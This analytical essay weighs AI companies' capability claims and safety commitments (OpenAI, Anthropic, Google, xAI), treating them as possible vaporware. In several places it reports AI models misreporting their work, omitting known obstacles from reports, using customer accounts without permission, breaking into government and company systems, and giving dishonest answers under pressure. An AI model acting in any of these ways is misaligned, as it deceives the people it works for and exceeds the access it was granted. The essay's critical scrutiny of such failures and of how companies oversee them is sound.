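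Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of Astra 6.1, but they didn't want such decisions left to the company. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fall short, and asked for independent oversight of these decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered the decision one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be making such a choice.

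The decision is better evidence than a promise would have been, because OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product. But the sacrifice was modest. OpenAI published the safety report for the next Astra model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks beyond the October target. Both faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who don't want an assistant that misreports its work or uses their accounts without permission. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had got into websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government health portal, and it apologised for its response to the Australian incident on the day it confirmed the cancellation. A company that thought only about its profits might well have made the same choice. A developer would provide stronger evidence by withholding a model that its customers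 loved and that endangered only other people.

OpenAI's next release makes the decision harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a close reading of the safety report, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was also compared with GPT-6 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new models. Unless OpenAI publishes side-by-side results for GPT-6.1 Astra and the new models, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the fault or accepted less of it.

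On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety report for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Here too, someone checking whether "GPT-6.1" had appeared in October could have wrongly recorded an on-time release.

Delays that developers attribute to safety could be excused to avoid penalising caution, but it would be safer to do so only if the developer had published its standard beforehand and then showed the results that fell short. Otherwise, any late developer could easily cite safety, and the claim would be hard to disprove. OpenAI described the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra only in general language. When asked about "scope and authorisation", Barez replied that the company had not publicly explained the terms and that he could only offer his own reading of them.

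## Capability claims that outsiders cannot yet test

Buyers could tell that the new Siri was late because they owned the phone it was supposed to run on. But many of the boldest AI announcements are about systems that outsiders can't use or that don't exist yet. These capability claims come in three kinds, and different evidence would disprove each.

A staged demonstration presents a system doing something, usually on video. It is false if the system didn't do what viewers think they are seeing, and the original inputs and outputs would prove it. A reported result is a statement that an unreleased system achieved something, such as a test score. It is false if the system didn't achieve it under the stated conditions. Testing the released product may not settle this, because it may be a different version. A forecast gives a date by which a system will be able to do something. If the wording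 makes clear what counts, the forecast fails when the date passes and no system can do it, but that doesn't show that the forecaster was lying.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a six-minute video. In it, Gemini appears to talk almost without pause as someone draws a duck, hides a ball under cups and plays rock, paper, scissors. Google had filmed the person's hands first, then sent the model still frames from the footage with typed prompts. In a note with the video, Google disclosed only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers.

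The typed prompts also gave the model more help than the video showed. Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand alone, but Google showed in a blog post the same day that it had given the model pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that this was a game.

Google confirmed to Bloomberg the next day how it had made the video. One of Gemini's leaders replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. This reply recast the demonstration as a forecast. The forecast proved fairly accurate, since by 2025 people could talk to Gemini about whatever their phone's camera was pointed at, but the video still misled viewers about what the model could do in December 2023. Unlike Ovation, which had a mock-up, Google had a working model, and it had published enough about its method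 for outsiders to discover within a day that the video was misleading.

### OpenAI's score for o3

In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said on a livestream that o3, a reasoning model the company had not yet released, could solve over 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Other models solved less than 2 percent. Chen said o3 could do this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power spent on each problem. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, ran its own test and found that o3 solved about 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

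Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap as a reason to scrutinise AI test scores. That is good advice, but the gap doesn't show that Chen's claim was false. Epoch had tested a version that used less computing power, on a later and larger set of problems, and OpenAI's own December results included a lower score close to Epoch's. Chen was probably telling the truth about a version of o3 that customers never got. His claim still misled anyone who took it as a description of the coming product, and only specialists would have understood the warning in his remark about compute.

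In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to all the solutions except those in a holdout set. Epoch admitted that it hadn't been clear enough about this. A company that has the answers could train its model on them, although nobody has shown that OpenAI did. Despite OpenAI's funding, Epoch published a score that embarrassed the company.

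The test also had faulty problems. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the institute corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in the three lower tiers. Both the 25 percent and the 10 percent figures predate the corrections, so the faults probably don't explain the gap, but they do make both figures less exact than they sounded.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic worried that criminals would use such a model to break into systems, so it gave access only to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, to let them fix the flaws in that software first.

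The announcement contained two claims, that Mythos could find many serious flaws and that it was far better at this than earlier models. Only the second claim could justify restricting access, because attackers could already use the earlier models.

Anthropic immediately described several flaws as evidence. The software's maintainers had already fixed these, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of its description, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the text. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can check it against the hash from April. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by then, but outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real until they can read it.

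In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. A reader commented that without those details Schneier couldn't know the claim was false either.

Some of the doubt came from an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws. AISLE gave eight cheaper models the relevant pieces of code from two of Anthropic's examples. All eight found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully identified the flaw in OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported the FreeBSD result as evidence against the idea that only Mythos could do such work.

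Finding a flaw is much easier if someone has already pointed to the right piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security specialist, notes that AISLE's prompt for OpenBSD also told the models which operations to consider. When another company, Semgrep, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the whole files and simply asked for vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. The essay also reports that Schneier advises AISLE. AISLE had a commercial interest in the experiment's result, as Anthropic had in its announcement, though that is no reason to dismiss the experiment.

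Daniel Stenberg's doubts are harder to attribute to self-interest. He leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. He never got the access to Mythos that Anthropic had promised, so someone else ran it on curl for him. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan produced five supposed vulnerabilities, of which the curl team confirmed one. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. However, other AI tools had already scanned curl repeatedly, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws that it found with Mythos in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

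The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, tested a month later, finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed.

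These simulations test whether a model can break into networks, but Anthropic's main claim was about finding unknown flaws and writing programs to exploit them. On ExploitBench, which tests the second skill, Mythos took full control through 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed one or two. Anthropic helped fund or otherwise supported the development of that test, much as OpenAI had with FrontierMath. But the security company XBOW also found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws, especially from source code. The essay seems about right in concluding that Mythos was probably much better than its rivals at finding and exploiting new flaws, but not much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in general, and that it cost more to run.

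The claim about thousands of serious flaws began as the model's own estimate. In its May update, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in free software that Mythos had rated high or critical. They found 90.6 percent to be real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62.4 percent, or 1,094. Together with the flaws that partners found in their own software, these results make "thousands" quite believable.

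In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. He counted 202 fixed flaws and 245 withdrawn ones, and doubted that over 90 percent could be real. This comparison is too harsh on Anthropic, because 2,096 reported flaws were still waiting for a fix, and withdrawing a bad report presumably takes less time than repairing a real flaw. His other findings are more troubling. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic also claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice the number in its ledger.

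Stenberg had a similar problem in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service sent him 45 supposed vulnerabilities. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were good but that the service labelled far too many things as vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model runs the service, so the model may not have been Mythos.

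Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards strong enough. A public release would normally let anyone test a capability claim, but Fable 5's safeguards block hacking, the ability in question. Security professionals can apply for fuller access, so Anthropic still has a good deal of control over who tests its most striking claim.

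### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". OpenAI also aimed to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman gave clear dates, but his post didn't specify what an intern would have to do.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't mention hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set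 the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Three days of wasted agent work would count as much as three days that led to a discovery.

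The success rates are more useful. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits the definition, since interns work under direction and need help. But the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so a system that only occasionally finished a three-day task might qualify.

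OpenAI probably did have a useful research assistant by September, and many people would call it an intern. But the original wording was too vague to settle whether OpenAI had met its goal, and a much weaker system could also have passed. To make the forecast testable, OpenAI would have needed to publish a set of tasks in October 2025, with a required success rate and a limit on human help, and let an outsider grade the results. It could still do this for the 2028 goal. When Altman announced that goal, he said that OpenAI would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The definition would be more useful if OpenAI published it well before the deadline.

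### Large claims that came true

The strongest objection to comparing AI claims with vaporware is that many of the major AI claims came true. In December 2024, a claimed score of 25 percent on FrontierMath sounded extraordinary. Two years later, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and outsiders could check the answers without access to the systems.

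Developers published some of these results as computer-checked proofs without releasing the models that found them. In Lean, a language for such proofs, the author writes out the theorem and every step of the argument, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a person or an unreleased model wrote the proof. Readers still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that takes much less work than checking the proof.

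Even when a model produces a proof, outsiders have to trust the company about how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempt cost and how much the staff helped. In principle, a company could present a human proof as a machine's, though it would first need people who could solve the problem.

Software flaws, like proofs, are hard to find but relatively easy to check, which is why outsiders could confirm so many of the Mythos findings. A test score is harder to confirm because someone has to run the model again. Confirming that a model won't do something dangerous is harder still, since no single output can prove it.

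David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts much of this but still uses the word "vaporware". *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (Karpf, 2026) has the subtitle "A.I. isn't vaporware. But the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is." He grants that programmers find AI coding tools useful, but calls this an "interesting, but bounded, phenomenon". In a November interview with Riley (2026), in *Back to the Futurity*, he admitted that AI kept passing tests in ways that would have surprised him a year or two before. He still thought the companies' stories about the future were "obviously false", mainly because their valuations would make sense only if AI took over nearly the whole economy.

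Karpf's position is consistent, because confirmed results don't make every forecast true. *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* (Wright, 2026) reports that Altman conceded in August that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", though he was talking about how slowly people adopt AI. But Karpf's financial argument is mostly evidence that investors may lose money, and he says himself that the dot-com crash didn't mean the internet was nothing. A promised future with no date also can't be late, so it is hard to see how anyone could show whether it is vaporware.

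Karpf's own forecasts also seem to have changed. In another essay he doubted that AI would become a general-purpose technology and expected it to matter about as much as the word processor. In the November interview he said that "we can probably call it" one, though he dislikes the term. He openly acknowledged his surprise, but a critic who called the AI future vaporware in January would have had to retract part of that claim by then.

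The proofs make OpenAI's 2028 forecast more plausible, since a model that can settle famous problems in mathematics is closer to being a researcher than o3 was. But they don't make OpenAI any more likely to judge its own success strictly. In Levy's model, a firm's record of honesty makes a false announcement profitable, and a developer whose theorems all prove correct will more easily persuade people of claims that nobody can check.

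## Safety commitments as promises, and how far they have been kept

Outsiders can eventually test most capability claims, because companies usually want to sell what they build. But a company can keep selling its product without showing anyone whether it has kept its safety commitments, which makes those commitments hard to compare with vaporware. Companies also word some commitments so loosely that it is difficult to say what would count as breaking them.

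### Promises and statements of intent

A company that promises to do something commits to doing it even if it later becomes inconvenient. If the company only states what it currently intends to do, it can change its plans without breaking its word.

Safety frameworks contain both kinds of statement. Meta wrote in its framework that if a model reached the critical level of risk and Meta could not reduce that risk, "we will stop development". xAI wrote that its framework outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes both in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta would break its promise if it kept developing such a model, but xAI would hardly be breaking a promise if it left its procedures unused.

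Product announcements also vary in how firm they are. Steve Ballmer promised Windows "before the snow falls", while Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might totally fail to build its research intern on time, so his listeners knew how much weight to put on the date. Safety statements are harder to sort because companies and governments tend to call all of them commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) quote a 2023 statement in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company could claim to have kept that commitment by hiring one more person for such a team.

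### How a commitment differs from a product

Apple said which autumn the new Siri would arrive, so buyers could tell when it was late. Many safety commitments have no date. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they had no deadline to miss. In safety frameworks, the deadline is usually an event, such as a model's release. The developer says it will test the model before then, but it chooses the release date itself.

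Safety commitments also tend to be conditional. A developer typically promises a safeguard only if a model is found to have a dangerous ability, and the developer runs the tests that decide this. By METR's reading, nine of twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Conditions can greatly narrow a commitment. For example, the first version of the 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that never built one did not have to test anything under them.

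A developer can fail to keep a conditional promise by leaving out the safeguard or by not recognising that its model has the dangerous ability. The second failure need not involve dishonesty. People who would lose a product launch over a positive test have a reason to read a borderline result as negative. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy that Anthropic has since rewritten, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

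Users are unlikely to notice either kind of failure. If a developer doesn't test whether its chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, the chatbot answers ordinary questions just as well.

Outsiders who want to check whether a developer has kept its safety promises must rely mainly on what it publishes, unless it gives them access as testers or officials. The most important documents are its safety framework and the safety report that comes with each new model, which critics can compare for mismatches. This puts more open developers at a disadvantage, because publishing precise rules and detailed results makes it easier for critics to find broken promises.

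| Announcement | Date | Condition | Would users notice a failure? | Who can check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple: new Siri | Autumn 2024 | None | Yes | Anyone with the phone |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | February 2025 | None | No | Anyone who looks for it |
| Add safeguards to a model with dangerous abilities | Before release | The developer finds those abilities | No | The developer, and partly readers of its safety report |
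| OpenAI: 20 percent of its computing power for safety research | July 2027 | None | No | OpenAI and its staff |
| Hire an outside auditor (White House accord) | 31 December 2026 | None | No | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |

Promising to publish a document or hire someone is therefore quite like announcing a product, except that users won't miss the document or the hire if it never arrives. The comparison fits much less well for promises to act on the result of a safety test, which are unfortunately also the ones that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

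### What companies could show for their 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues' study is the most thorough check on a set of safety commitments. It covers the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. These included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), protecting model weights from theft, and reporting what models can and can't do.

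The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts red-team its models. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the initial disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

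The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. The average for the security of model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The paper also gives 23 percent for weight security. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which gets zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another. The lower figure fits the text better, where 11 companies score zero and none gets full marks. The same mix-up may explain why Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives an overall average of 52 percent.

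A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, from the company itself, that it had kept a promise. The company may still have kept it, so the scores don't show the share of promises that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly.

Companies have legitimate reasons to say little about weight security, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Meta also scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main Llama models. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

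The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but several earned their points because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

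The study therefore measures how well companies document their conduct, and gives only indirect evidence of what they actually do. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the kinds of risk named in the commitments, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority.

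Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed that September. These two comparisons are nearly the same, because the July signatories were the forum's six members plus Inflection. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices matched the commitments better. If so, making the commitments may have done little to raise their scores.

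Finding out would require knowing what each company changed after it signed. The researchers suggest that companies report these changes publicly about six months after making a commitment. They also want each commitment to fit the company making it and to specify what would count as keeping it.

### xAI's late framework and its limit on dishonesty

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten of these were among the original 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. METR's count did not include the other six original companies: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of these six may have published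 one in the year since.

Besides publishing a framework, the companies were supposed to say what level of danger would make them act. METR found such capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, eight of them from the original 16 signatories. Ten months after the deadline, about half of those signatories had delivered what they promised in Seoul.

xAI did publish something by February 2025, but Gallagher describes it as a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, six months late. In the draft, xAI had said it would finish within three months, so the slippage is only a little over three months if measured from its second date. Windows 1.0 looks more punctual for the same reason. xAI doesn't seem to have given a public reason for the delay, though it could fairly say that it had met the first date with a draft, much as software companies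 ship a beta version.

xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July 2025, before it had finished its rules for releasing models. The rules would have been most useful for that release, so the delay mattered more than a delay to a word processor would have.

The August framework contained one unusually clear rule. xAI would not release a model that gave dishonest answers more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent.

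xAI's reply was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. There is something to this, because programmers seldom ask a coding tool the kinds of question that MASK contains. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater with coding tools, because they can act on a computer as well as talk. I.e. the exception covers the models for which dishonesty might do the most damage.

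Even if xAI was right about the risk, it claimed the exception only when it needed one. If it had written "general-purpose models only" into the framework a week earlier, critics could have called the rule too narrow, but they couldn't have said xAI broke it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The limit may have led xAI to improve the model, or a company that sets its own limit and runs its own test may usually be able to find a way to pass. We can't tell which from one score.

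### Disputes over wording and coverage

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it might help someone do serious damage by hacking. The Midas Project said the framework then required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not added them before the release. California had just required large developers by law to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI disputed the claim that it had violated this law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

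OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that it had explained this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this.

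OpenAI's reading is plausible as a view about risk, because a model that can't work by itself for long has less opportunity to cause trouble that nobody asked for. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. So even on OpenAI's reading, the release depended on a judgement that outsiders couldn't repeat.

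Critics also denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. She also points out that OpenAI said at the start of its safety report it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded 29 pages in that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

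The timing counts against OpenAI more than the wording does. OpenAI published its clarification in the same report that announced the model, at a point when a stricter reading of its framework would have delayed the launch. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, but no independent body could interpret OpenAI's framework that way before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

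This kind of argument rarely arises with products. Apple could say that the new Siri was taking longer than expected, but it couldn't claim to have released it by disputing what "release" meant.

Google's dispute, also in February 2026, was over whether tests on an older release covered a new one. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

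The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also done further safety evaluations and had concluded from them that it could safely release the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the older one.

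That inference is reasonable but unproven. Google's two answers also fit together a little awkwardly. If the old evaluations applied, further ones were unnecessary, though a careful company might have run them anyway. If Google did run them before the launch, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since the commitment Gallagher quotes is to carry out evaluations. The complaint is partly that nobody could see them.

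A jump from 31 to 85 percent looks like a material increase in performance. But puzzle-solving isn't itself dangerous, and Google might say it meant performance on the dangerous tasks its framework covers. Google could have avoided the dispute by naming the tests and the size of increase that would trigger a new evaluation.

Most of the charges against xAI, OpenAI and Google come from one watchdog, which looks for violations and gives its own side of each argument. The underlying facts are less partisan, because they come largely from documents and test scores that the companies published. Seoul signatories with no framework can't be accused of breaking one, so the charges don't show that these three companies behave worse than those signatories.

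### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to safety research and set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Ten months later, both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing several people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

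OpenAI answered that it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to help it reach its safety goals. Altman told Leike that he was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". Neither response included figures.

Strictly, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep this promise, because it gave itself four years. It never said publicly how much of the computing power it would provide each year, so it could have planned to provide most of it at the end. It also promised only a share of what it had secured by mid-2023, which must be a small fraction of what it has now. OpenAI may since have used the promised amount on similar research without meaning to fulfil the promise, but only its own records could show whether it has.

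But the people who joined the team in 2023 needed the computing power while they were there. If a software company announced a product and disbanded the group building it ten months later, customers would assume that it had dropped the product, whatever the official release date. The case resembles one version of the Xenix story, in which Microsoft still meant to keep its promise but had nobody working on it.

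Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people left and talked. Readers could not have found it in OpenAI's published documents, the way they found the mismatch over GPT-5.3-Codex. Of the broken promises in these cases, one about money or computing power inside a company may be the least likely to be detected, even though a figure like 20 percent sounds precise.

### The White House accord

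On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also said they would work to ensure that their tools don't hack into or access systems in unintended ways. The pact is one page long. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution"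 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

In that form the accord had the same weakness as the 2023 commitments, since it contained no dates. The White House supplied dates on 3 December, after a meeting with the signatories (with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place). Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

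The promise to hire an auditor is about as easy to check as a release date, because it has a deadline and no conditions. A company keeps it by signing a contract with an auditor by that date. If a company won't name its auditor, people can reasonably treat the promise as unkept until it does. The promise to form a safety team is almost as definite but much less demanding, because companies such as OpenAI have had safety teams for years and may not need to change anything.

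Hiring an auditor is only a step towards an audit, though. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments covers publishing the auditors' findings. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm with a narrow brief and little access, and an outsider checking the pledges would have to record the promise as kept.

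The order of the deadlines is also strange. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have no agreed standard to audit against. The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. Gallagher, writing before the accord, argued that audits achieve little if the standards are hollow, and compared AI with accounting, where companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. In the United States, a separate board supervised by a federal regulator writes them.

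The board review is the least certain of the five. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. A company whose committee hasn't met by then will have missed the target, but could still claim to have kept its commitment, which was only to aim for that date.

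## When a company rewrites its own commitment

OpenAI, Google and xAI all argued that they had stayed within the wording of their safety frameworks, while Anthropic changed the wording of its own in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had said that Anthropic would stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that general rule. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. Nobody has shown that its models had reached the point where it had to stop, so it may never have broken the rule, but it did withdraw a promise that other people had been counting on.

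### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) set out "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the safeguards it needed. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling", meaning it would stop making models more capable until the safeguards caught up. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

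Anthropic presented this as a promise that didn't depend on anyone else. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company as "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect". In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic had also argued that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning leads to a "race to the bottom".

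Anthropic also wrote in version 1.0 that the framework "will evolve over time". The company expected most changes to be small. It could imagine loosening the framework substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and said it would consult governments first.

By May 2025, Anthropic had widened the exception. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise to pause training. But under a new footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

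| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause | Pause training of equally or more capable models until security catches up | No general duty to pause |
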